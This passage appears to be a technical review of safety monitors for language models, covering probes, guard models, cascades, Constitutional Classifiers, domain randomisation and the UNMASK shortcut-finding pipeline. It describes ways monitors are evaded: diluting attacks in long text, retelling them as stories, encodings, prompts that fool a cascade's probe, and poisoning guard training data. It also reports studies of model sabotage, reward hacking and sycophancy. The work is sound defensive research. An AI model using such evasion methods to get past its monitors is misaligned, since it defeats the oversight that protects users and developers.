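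The published test errors fit a weight of 2 on missed attacks, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, the error would be about 4.2% instead of 2.6% for the selected probe, and about 3.1% instead of 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. This discrepancy doesn't affect the individual error rates, so they are a safer basis for comparing the methods.

The earlier version of the study put a weight of 1 on missed attacks. With that weight, the selected probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as with the final weights. Choosing the weights is a policy decision about how much harm and inconvenience to accept, and a different developer could reasonably choose others.

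### Stories and conversations

The researchers also instructed three Gemini models to detect cyber misuse in the prompts. They report that language models are inherently more robust to distribution shift because they are more general, but the results support this for only some shifts.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
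| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Attacks over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks retold as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Hard-negative conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 14.8% |

The probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks. Flash did better on stories and conversations, while the probe did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on hard negatives. Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed more than half of the long attacks, so using a general language model as the classifier does not by itself prevent dilution. The paper says that one rolling-window variant outperformed all the language models, but in its main results Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than that variant.

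Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories by rewriting each short attack so that the request became a natural part of a narrative. Rewriting could have removed the harm, so an attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and produced a harmful reply. An automatic judge compared that reply with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the plain request. This check is stricter than labelling the rewritten prompt because it tests whether the user would get something harmful.

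The selected probe still missed 42.5% of the stories, five times its miss rate on the plain requests. Storytelling also hid harmful content from three of the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested. The test set has no harmless stories, which would be needed to tell whether the probe treats narrative as a sign of safety or just fails to find the request inside it. Some other probes missed far fewer stories, but mostly because they flagged more of everything. The moving-average probe missed 14.2% of the stories and flagged 75.4% of the hard-negative conversations.

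In a separate experiment, the attacking model got up to ten attempts, with feedback after each one on whether it had succeeded. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt with fresh randomness. A single attempt with the best attack prompt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had that chance, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time, though the true figure would be lower because no rewrite works for some requests. Monitoring a user's repeated attempts may therefore be as important as judging each prompt well.

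### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Running Flash on every prompt is expensive, so the researchers tested a cascade. Prompts with a low probe score pass, prompts with a high score get flagged, and only those in between go to the language model. (Anthropic's cascades instead send everything above one threshold to the second stage.)

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. Suppose the probe is confident about 920 of 1,000 prompts and uncertain about the other 80.

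| | Errors on 920 confident cases | Errors on 80 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Language model alone | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Cascade | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The gain in this invented example comes from the two classifiers making different mistakes. In the Gemini study, error was lowest when about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, and a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals for most settings overlap and the researchers compared the settings on the test data.

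A cascade only helps with a distribution shift if the shift makes the probe uncertain. In the dilution example, the mean probe gave the 10,000-token attack a score of −0.975, almost the same as a completely harmless prompt. No sensible band around the threshold would include that score, so the cascade would never send the prompt to the language model. An attacker could exploit this by finding a wording that makes the probe confident that a harmful prompt is harmless. A developer could also send the language model a small random sample of the prompts that the probe confidently passed, which would at least reveal such failures.

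### Specialised supervisors and general models

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a broader comparison by the French research centre CeSIA, tested five supervision systems sold or released for use with chatbots. Here too, general language models that only had to classify a prompt as harmful or benign consistently did better. The tests used 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

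The specialised systems often reacted to the wording around a request rather than the request itself. Some flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was placed in a jailbreak template, but did not flag a plain question about making a bomb. LLM Guard, one of these systems, did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts in Base64, a simple text encoding. The probes that learned the phrasing of one dataset failed in a similar way.

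The comparison was somewhat uneven because several of the specialised systems were built to detect jailbreaks rather than direct harmful questions. The overall score in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives 25% weight to detecting disguised requests, 25% to detecting direct ones and 50% to false alarms on direct harmless prompts. It leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so it doesn't penalise the hot chocolate error. Including them would probably have widened the gap.

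*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, has since narrowed the claim. It tested 33 systems, including newer guard models and GPT-5.4, and found that the best specialised systems matched the best general models on undisguised content. For replies, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of harmful examples and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, both with no false alarms. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds, while GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds.

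General models kept their advantage on disguised requests, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The median specialised system flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak formats, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Newer or larger general models usually raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors but did not reliably catch more attacks. General models also did badly on some formats, such as requests drawn in ASCII art, where their median detection rate was 10.1%.

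Prompt injection was an exception. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models' instructions covered harm, not injection, and a better instruction might have reduced the gap. Together with the Gemini results, this suggests that general models are useful as a second check when a request has an unfamiliar form, but are a poor replacement for testing each shift separately.

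### From long prompts to long replies

Dilution also weakens guard models that read replies. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful prompts and replies placed inside neutral text of up to about 32,000 words. The share of harmful texts they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest versions. WildGuard's share fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, partly because many of its answers were no longer in a usable format, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

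To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage.

| Filler | Caught at about 250 words | Caught at about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Dilution caused most of the loss, though length alone caused some of it. Dilution also helps explain why HarmBench missed so many padded replies in the work of Eiras and colleagues. As the neutral text grew, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level in six of the guards. The attention probe's weights on a harmful passage would fall in much the same way.

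The guards caught harmful passages in replies most often when those passages came at the very beginning. This may be because the guards' training data contained few replies that turn harmful later, as was true of HaloGuard 2.0's first training set.

Chen and colleagues' most effective remedy was to split the text into chunks and flag the whole text if the guard flagged any chunk. They set the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. On their main benchmark, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 64.9% to 82.0%, but the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. Flagging a text because of any one chunk is a form of taking the maximum across chunks. A text of 32,768 words has 128 chunks of 256 words, so a false alarm rate of only 0.1% per chunk would become 12% for the whole text if the errors were independent. The method could also miss harm that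 only becomes clear across several chunks.

A monitor that can stop a reply while the model is writing has the same problem even if its formula contains no maximum, because it can raise a false alarm at every token. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per token, a 2,000-token reply would have a 2% chance of being wrongly cut off. Requiring several high scores in a row, or averaging scores over a window of tokens, reduces that risk but delays the decision.

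The cost of running an attention probe on replies need not be an obstacle. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its average as each token arrives:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + βₙ₊₁(vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ).

Here Aₙ is the average after n tokens, vₙ₊₁ is the new token's value and βₙ₊₁ is its share of the total attention weight so far. The probe only has to store two numbers per head. Because β tends to shrink as the total weight grows, a late harmful passage is diluted and moves the average less than an early one.

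Later studies have applied probes to the model's output. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses a probe to read activations during the first few tokens of a reply, and replaces the reply with a refusal if the probe's score is above 0.5. It targets attacks in which the user supplies the opening of the model's answer. This method can stop a harmful answer before it contains anything useful, but it cannot catch a reply that turns harmful after the opening.

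*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect sabotage by the model itself rather than misuse by users. The probes did better than every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, used a fraction of the compute, and generalised well to very different test settings. False alarms may still be a problem in realistic deployments, especially when a model takes thousands of actions in a single task, any of which could trigger the monitor.

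## Domain randomisation and the synthetic training data of Constitutional Classifiers

Pooling and windows change how a probe combines a text's tokens, but they don't stop it from learning shortcuts in its training data. Domain randomisation instead varies nuisance features in that data widely and independently of the label, so that they don't help a classifier predict it.

### Random textures for a robot's camera

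The method comes from robotics, where researchers often train on simulated images because labelled photographs are expensive. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. All the training images with known object positions came from a simulator. The researchers didn't try to make these images realistic. They gave each scene a random appearance instead:

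- The table held up to ten other objects of random shapes, which the network had to ignore.
- Every surface, including the target object, had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern.
- The number, position and direction of the lights varied.
- The camera moved within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, with small changes in its angle and field of view.
- The software added random noise to the image.

The target's size and shape stayed fixed, as did the height of the table, because the network needed them to work out the location.

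The researchers then tested the network on 480 real photographs of eight objects. It located them with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

Tobin and colleagues left out parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

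| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving other objects out of the training images hardly changed the error on photographs of the target alone, but it quadrupled the error when other objects were present. A developer who tested only on photographs of the target alone would have missed the problem.

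Accuracy fell significantly when the 10,000 training images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. If text behaves similarly, a developer would gain more from adding new styles than more examples in a few familiar ones.

### Randomising the style of a text

For a monitor, the equivalent of a random texture is a random style. Let x be a training text with label y, and let Tₛ(x) be the same text rewritten in style s. For each text, the software draws s from a distribution q that is the same for harmful and harmless texts. Training then looks for the monitor f that minimises the expected loss

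E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Eₛ [ ℓ(f(Tₛ(x)), y) ],

where ℓ measures how far the monitor's score is from the label. A rule such as "flag lists" now does no better than chance, because lists are equally common in both classes.

The two-dimensional example of style and harm shows the effect on a linear classifier. When style and harm always coincided in training, the weights were 4 on style and 1 on harm. After randomisation, half of the harmful texts average +2 on the style dimension and half average −2, so their overall mean is zero. The same is true of the harmless texts. Dividing the difference between the class means by the variance, as before, gives

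style: (0 − 0) / 5 = 0,
harm: (0.5 − (−0.5)) / 1 = 1.

The variance of style is 5 because the random choice of +2 or −2 adds 4 to the original scatter of 1.

| | Original training data | Randomised training data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on style | 4 | 0 |
| Weight on harm | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on texts like the original data | 98% | 69% |
| Accuracy on the two missing combinations | 3% | 69% |

Randomisation removes the shortcut, but it doesn't make harm easier to detect. A developer who compared the two classifiers on a test set from the original collection would see accuracy fall by 29 points and might discard the better one. The comparison needs a test set in which style and harm are unrelated.

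### When randomisation fails

Drawing s at random isn't enough if the rewriting leaves traces of the old style. A numbered list may turn into a paragraph full of "first", "next" and "finally", for example. Suppose that a quarter of each text's original style survives in the example above. The two classes then differ by 1 on the style dimension, and the weight on style is 0.31. A harmful text in the pure harmless style would score

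0.31 × (−2) + 0.5 = −0.12

on average, so the classifier would still pass it. One way to check for such traces is to train a second classifier to guess the original style from the rewritten text. If it succeeds, the rewriting has not removed the correlation.

The rewriting also has to keep the label correct. This is easy in a simulator, because the software chooses the object's position before it draws the scene, and changing the colours doesn't affect that position. But a language model that turns harmful instructions into a story may drop the details that made them harmful, and the monitor would then learn to flag a harmless story. Length is especially hard to randomise because shortening a text usually removes some of its substance.

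Finally, the training data has to cover the styles the monitor will encounter. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variation in the simulator, the real world would look like "just another variation". But their network performed poorly with extra objects on the table when its training scenes contained none. Similarly, randomising a monitor's training data over lists, paragraphs and tables gives little reason to expect good results on stories. An attacker can also search for a style outside the training range.

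### Augmentation leaves part of the correlation

Plain data augmentation adds altered copies to the training set and keeps the originals. If style correlates with harm in the originals, part of that correlation remains. The table shows this for the same example, with copies in randomly chosen styles.

| Training data | Style matches harm | Weight on style, with harm at 1 | Average score of a harmful text in harmless style |
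|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 100% | 4.00 | −7.50 |
| Originals and one copy of each | 75% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Originals and three copies of each | 62.5% | 0.21 | +0.08 |
| Copies only | 50% | 0.00 | +0.50 |

One copy of each text removes most of the weight on style, but the average harmful text in the harmless style still passes. Catching it takes three copies. This calculation may be too pessimistic for large models, because the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data in the LessWrong experiments.

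The copies also have to change the feature that causes the problem. If a developer paraphrased every sentence of a list but kept the bullets, bullets and harm would stay perfectly correlated, however many copies the developer made. In the probe study, training on copies with typing errors recovered most of the lost detection because those copies contained nearly the same errors as the test.

### Penalising inconsistent verdicts

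A consistency penalty works on the monitor's scores instead of the make-up of the training set. It adds the term

λ · E[ (f(x) − f(T(x)))² ]

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. In the two-dimensional example, changing a text's style from −2 to +2 changes a linear score by four times the weight on style. A large λ therefore pushes that weight toward zero, as randomisation does. The penalty requires no labels, so a developer could apply it to unlabelled replies from a deployed product.

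The penalty's lack of labels is also a weakness. Suppose a monitor scores harmful content 0.9 when it is written as a list and 0.1 when it is written as a story. Domain randomisation labels both versions harmful and pushes both scores up. The penalty only pushes the two scores together, so it lowers the correct score as strongly as it raises the wrong one. Some methods hold the original text's score fixed and adjust only the altered version's score. If the original score is wrong, these methods train the monitor to give the altered version the same wrong score.

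Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that this kind of training can strengthen some faults. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned language models to have one of four faults, then trained them to be more consistent. Two of their seven methods are close to the penalty described here. One trains a model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue as it gave without the cue. The other does the same for the model's activations. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, with 20 runs per result.

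| Fault | Consistent answers | Consistent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Of the faults tested, the spurious correlation most resembles a shortcut that a monitor might learn. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from data that linked mentions of "ambiance" to particular scores, and the test data reversed this link. Neither change in the table is statistically significant. The other five methods, which fine-tuned models on their own answers, reduced this fault in about half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. Consistency training therefore didn't reliably remove the shortcut.

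Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that appear erratically and reinforces those that survive small changes to the prompt. Reward hacking took many different forms, while the sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise each time. However, these models were often sycophantic even without the misleading cue, so the answers they learned to repeat already contained the fault. Across methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions that had already had ordinary safety and instruction training.

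These models wrote answers rather than classifying them, but a monitor's preference for bullets would also survive any rewording that keeps the bullets. Penalising disagreement between two such versions cannot weaken that preference, because the monitor already treats them alike. A consistency penalty is safest when it is added to labelled training and the versions being compared differ in the suspected feature.

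### Altered screenshots that made a model worse

Randomised data can also fail because of how a developer trains on it. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied models that find a button or field in a screenshot of a web page. They fine-tuned one model on pages with altered styles, smaller text or a 70% zoom. None of the three mixtures, each with 6,500 examples, improved accuracy on average.

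Fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples made the results worse. On zoomed-out pages with instructions that named the target directly, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. The model also lost accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard benchmark. The researchers think it learned artefacts of the alterations instead of learning to ignore them.

The data may not be the main cause, because fine-tuning on 25,000 examples from existing datasets also reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect the training method, which updated only a small add-on equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. Their alterations also varied less than those in the robotics study. Only the page style was random. The text always shrank by the same rule and the zoom was always 70%, so a model could learn to handle two zoom levels without learning to ignore zoom.

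A developer who randomises the styles in a monitor's training data should also train a second monitor, using the same recipe, on the same amount of unaltered data. If both monitors get worse, the randomised styles are probably not the cause.

### From a written constitution to training examples

Anthropic generated and varied the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues start with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. Some rules describe restricted content, such as help with producing chemical weapons, and others describe permitted content, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. The chemical-weapons constitution also classes content about unrelated crimes, such as phishing, as permitted, because other safeguards cover them and this classifier only has to recognise one kind of harm.

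The process has four main steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on topics from the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and another model filters out refusals.
3. The developers transform the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining these changes.
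4. They add a pool of harmless requests and replies from other sources to reduce false alarms.

The training set for the first system that outside testers attacked contained transformed versions of both harmful and harmless examples. This comes close to domain randomisation, because a feature that appears in both classes is less useful as a shortcut. But the paper doesn't report whether each transformation was equally common in both classes, or list layout, length or tone among the transformations. It also omits some details for security reasons. Translation changes nearly every word of a reply but usually preserves numbered lists, so a shortcut based on layout could survive it.

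The Constitutional Classifiers paper provides evidence that labels have to stay correct. The researchers generated additional attacks automatically, but many of the resulting conversations did not answer the harmful question. Training on these conversations as harmful examples made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept only attacks whose replies contained enough of the information in a reference answer.

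The researchers deliberately trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message contains. This is a reasonable exception to the rule that form shouldn't matter, because a monitor can't assess a reply it can't decode. However, the classifier may also flag a harmless puzzle that uses a cipher.

### What the ablations isolate

Sharma and colleagues varied the number of transformations in the training data and found that using more generally made the classifiers more robust. No published ablation separates the effect of translation from that of paraphrasing, or the effect of style changes from that of jailbreak techniques. The result therefore supports varied training data in general, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from invariance to style.

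A test on unfamiliar transformations gives stronger evidence that the classifiers generalise. The researchers collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the augmentation process. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

However, these techniques changed the prompts and affected the replies only indirectly. The output classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar attacks often degraded the model's answers, which made the replies look more suspicious. If so, the output classifier was partly reacting to how odd the replies looked, which helps against clumsy attacks but wouldn't help against an attack that produces a fluent, ordinary answer.

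The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking that prototype without finding a universal jailbreak (one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions). Because it refused so much, this result is not evidence that a monitor with few false alarms would resist attack as well.

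The later classifiers also raised far more false alarms on difficult chemistry, wrongly flagging 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, compared with 1.5% of those from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They may have associated technical language with harm. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was probably that smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

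### A generator's style on one class

The developers of HaloGuard 2.0 suspected that their guard had learned to tell two generators apart. A generator's habits can become a shortcut even when it writes examples for both classes, as in this invented training set:

| Writer | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| People | 0 | 500 | 0% |

Although the two classes are the same size, text in the language model's style is still more likely to be harmful in this data, and human-written text is always harmless. Paraphrasing the model's examples with the same model wouldn't help, because the paraphrases would share many of the model's stylistic habits.

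An input classifier with this shortcut would tend to miss harmful prompts, because people write most prompts. An output monitor with the same shortcut would tend to raise false alarms, because it checks text written by a language model. False alarms would be especially likely if the monitored model's style resembled the generator's.

Constitutional Classifiers may have a milder form of this problem. Their harmful examples are synthetic, while the harmless ones include synthetic text and the additional pool, which includes data Anthropic collected from contractors. The human testing suggests the effect on prompts is limited. Hundreds of people wrote attacks, and a classifier that treated human writing as a strong sign of safety would have let far more of those attacks through. The output classifier's false alarms are harder to interpret because the paper does not break them down by who or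 what wrote the text.

One ablation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Sharma and colleagues removed all the synthetic harmless examples from the training data, kept the additional pool, and found that including the synthetic examples had improved robustness by over 40%. They think these examples help the classifier learn where permitted content ends and restricted content begins. But without them, all the remaining synthetic text is harmful, so the generator's style also becomes a much better shortcut.

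A second ablation favours the researchers' explanation. Removing only some harmless topics, such as ordinary chemistry, also made the classifiers worse, even though the training data still contained harmless text from the same generator. Both mechanisms could contribute. A developer could separate their effects by keeping the topics of the harmless examples fixed and changing only the model that writes the examples.

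Guard models that learn from paraphrases of new attacks are more exposed to the problem. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework called Rapid Response, which they say Anthropic has adopted. When a new jailbreak gets past a classifier, a language model writes many variants of it, and the developers fine-tune the classifier on them. Huang and colleagues tested a version with a training set of 3,000 such variants and 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The language model's writing style therefore coincided almost completely with the harm label.

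A developer could reduce this correlation by having the same model paraphrase the harmless messages. If the model rewrote harmless text but refused to rewrite harmful text, however, only the harmless class would have its style. Huang and colleagues report that GPT and Claude models refused to write variants of jailbreaks, so they used Gemini models with adjustable safety filters.

Attackers can also plant shortcuts of this kind deliberately. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of a guard model's training data could make it flag nearly all harmless prompts in a chosen format.

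### Why the newer system reads the request and reply together

Better training data, including data in more varied styles, can't fix a monitor that lacks the information it needs. The "food flavorings" attack on the first Constitutional Classifiers could produce the same text as a harmless reply about cooking, so a classifier that read only the reply had to give both replies the same score.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in context as the model writes it. They also made this change because some attacks spread a forbidden request across a long, innocent-looking prompt. The model often has to reassemble the request before it can answer, so the attack is easier to detect once the reply has begun.

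The researchers used the existing prompt classifier unchanged as the new classifier, because they found that it also worked well on whole exchanges. It took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model now read the replies. The researchers then reduced the compute by screening exchanges with a smaller classifier, and later with an activation probe, before running the full one.

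Paid testers attacked all four versions. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to the old system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
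| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found four attacks on the old system that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average, and one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The final system did best, with one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too few to establish how much better it is. If it were as vulnerable as the old system, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities against the old system's 13, and a split that favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the classifiers protected different Claude models, and the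 questions and payments to testers changed between some rounds.

Paid participants in the bounty programme also missed some attacks. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The final system has a different first stage, so the same attacks may not work on it.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Only a small part of that reduction comes from the move to the final design, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the other exchange systems. All these figures include correct refusals, but harmful requests are rare enough that most of the refusals are probably false alarms.

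A monitor that reads the request as well as the reply may judge only the request, as HaloGuard 2.0 did after its first round of training. The red-teaming results can't rule this out, because blocking a dangerous request before the model answers also counts as a successful defence. Testing the classifier on matched pairs like those used for HaloGuard 2.0 would show whether it uses both the request and the reply.

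The newer classifiers still learn from synthetic data based on a constitution, so they could inherit shortcuts from its generator. For some probe experiments, the researchers also replaced the original labels with scores from a trained classifier, so the probe could pick up that classifier's shortcuts. They suggest using training data that better represents production traffic. For harmless replies, this would add the lengths, layouts and tones that the monitor encounters. Harmful replies are too rare in ordinary traffic to supply the same variety, so developers would still have to create harmful examples in varied styles.

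## Finding unknown shortcuts automatically and retraining without them

Randomising style and testing for invariance only cover the features that a developer or tester thinks to vary. UNMASK, a pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for shortcuts that nobody has listed. They tested it mainly on two classifiers of human writing, one that compares two sentences and one that flags toxic comments. They also ran its search stages on a benchmark of AI replies, but didn't test a model on it.

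### How UNMASK builds its list of patterns

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For a monitor, one pattern might be "the reply has more than three bullet points", with code that counts them. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't match its description.

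Code gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run on thousands of texts. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B to detect patterns directly, it agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% on patterns with several conditions.

In the second, statistical stage, the researchers split 5,000 training examples into parts of 70% and 30%. On the larger part, the software tests each pattern for an association with each label and corrects for the large number of tests. An association counts only if it appears again in the other 30%. The software then merges patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the best scores. On the sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 were distinct and had working code.

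By default, UNMASK discards any pattern found in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that it is part of the label's definition. This could be a problem for monitors. If 95% of the harmful replies in a dataset had bullets, the filter would discard that pattern, even though it would be the strongest shortcut in the data. The filter is optional, and a developer checking a monitor should probably turn it off.

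### What an odds ratio measures

UNMASK measures each association with an odds ratio. For the invented collection of bulleted replies, the counts are:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 450 | 50 |
| No bullets | 50 | 450 |

The odds of harm are 450 to 50 with bullets and 50 to 450 without them. Dividing the first by the second gives

(450 × 450) / (50 × 50) = 81.

A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5. After the invented product launches, 20% of harmful replies and 60% of harmless ones have bullets. The ratio falls to (20 × 40) / (80 × 60), or about 0.17, so bullets now suggest that a reply is harmless.

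The ratio describes only the data. It would be 81 whether a monitor trained on these 1,000 replies counted bullets or recognised harm.

### Editing a pattern out of the text

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, UNMASK first looks at texts where the pattern and the label disagree, such as the 50 harmless replies with bullets. If the model predicts "harmful" for these more often than for texts without bullets, the pattern goes on to a stricter test:

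1. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the pattern while keeping its correct label.
2. The pattern's code confirms that the pattern is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label. If the labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
4. The software measures how the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label y:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

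UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01. It changes the phrasing and keeps the content, whereas the content-replaced controls in the probe study did the reverse.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. They had trained both on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

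One of the patterns that only BERT used combines a word such as "is" or "there" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. It has an odds ratio of 5.39 for contradiction. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by an average of 6.8 points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same edited sentences, so the difference must come from the models. The evidence that RoBERTa does not use the other two patterns is weaker, because those tests had only 75 and 47 pairs of texts.

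All ten patterns had passed the first check for both models, so looking only at errors would have suggested that RoBERTa used four patterns that the edits did not confirm.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the editing test on both models. The paper cites this as further evidence that a strong correlation does not always become a shortcut. But the test had only 27 usable pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. A safer conclusion is that the experiment was too small to settle whether the models use this pattern.

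The list included one pattern based on length. When the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first, the label was more likely to be "neutral". Removing this difference lowered BERT's probability of "neutral" by 11.1 points, and RoBERTa also relied on it.

### How reliable the edits are

A human reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts and found that the original label was still correct for 94. The rate was 90% for sentence pairs, where some edits softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". Even a perfect classifier should become less confident of a contradiction after such a change. If 10% of the edits lowered the probability by 50 points each, the average would drop by five points, which is most of the effect for some patterns. But faulty edits should also affect RoBERTa, and it did not respond to the "no" or "none" pattern, which is evidence against faulty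 edits explaining the effect of that pattern.

Edits can also remove too little of a feature. In the paper's example, GPT-4o replaces "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code that detects negation checks for "not" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. The output of a classifier that relies on negation in general might hardly change. Replacing "I'm sorry" with "regrettably" could hide a monitor's reliance on apologies in the same way.

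When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK usually removes them all at once, so the resulting drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. For example, if GPT-4o turned a long bulleted reply into a short paragraph, the test couldn't show whether the monitor had reacted to the bullets or the length.

### Sentiment words as a control

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two datasets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten patterns in each, all based on words such as "awful" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough texts to be tested, and none passed. The average drops were only 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 points for IMDB.

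This result suggests that editing a text doesn't by itself lower a classifier's confidence, which helps answer an obvious objection to the method. It doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words, because the edits had to keep the review's sentiment and so replaced one way of expressing it with another. The control also used only one model and one training run.

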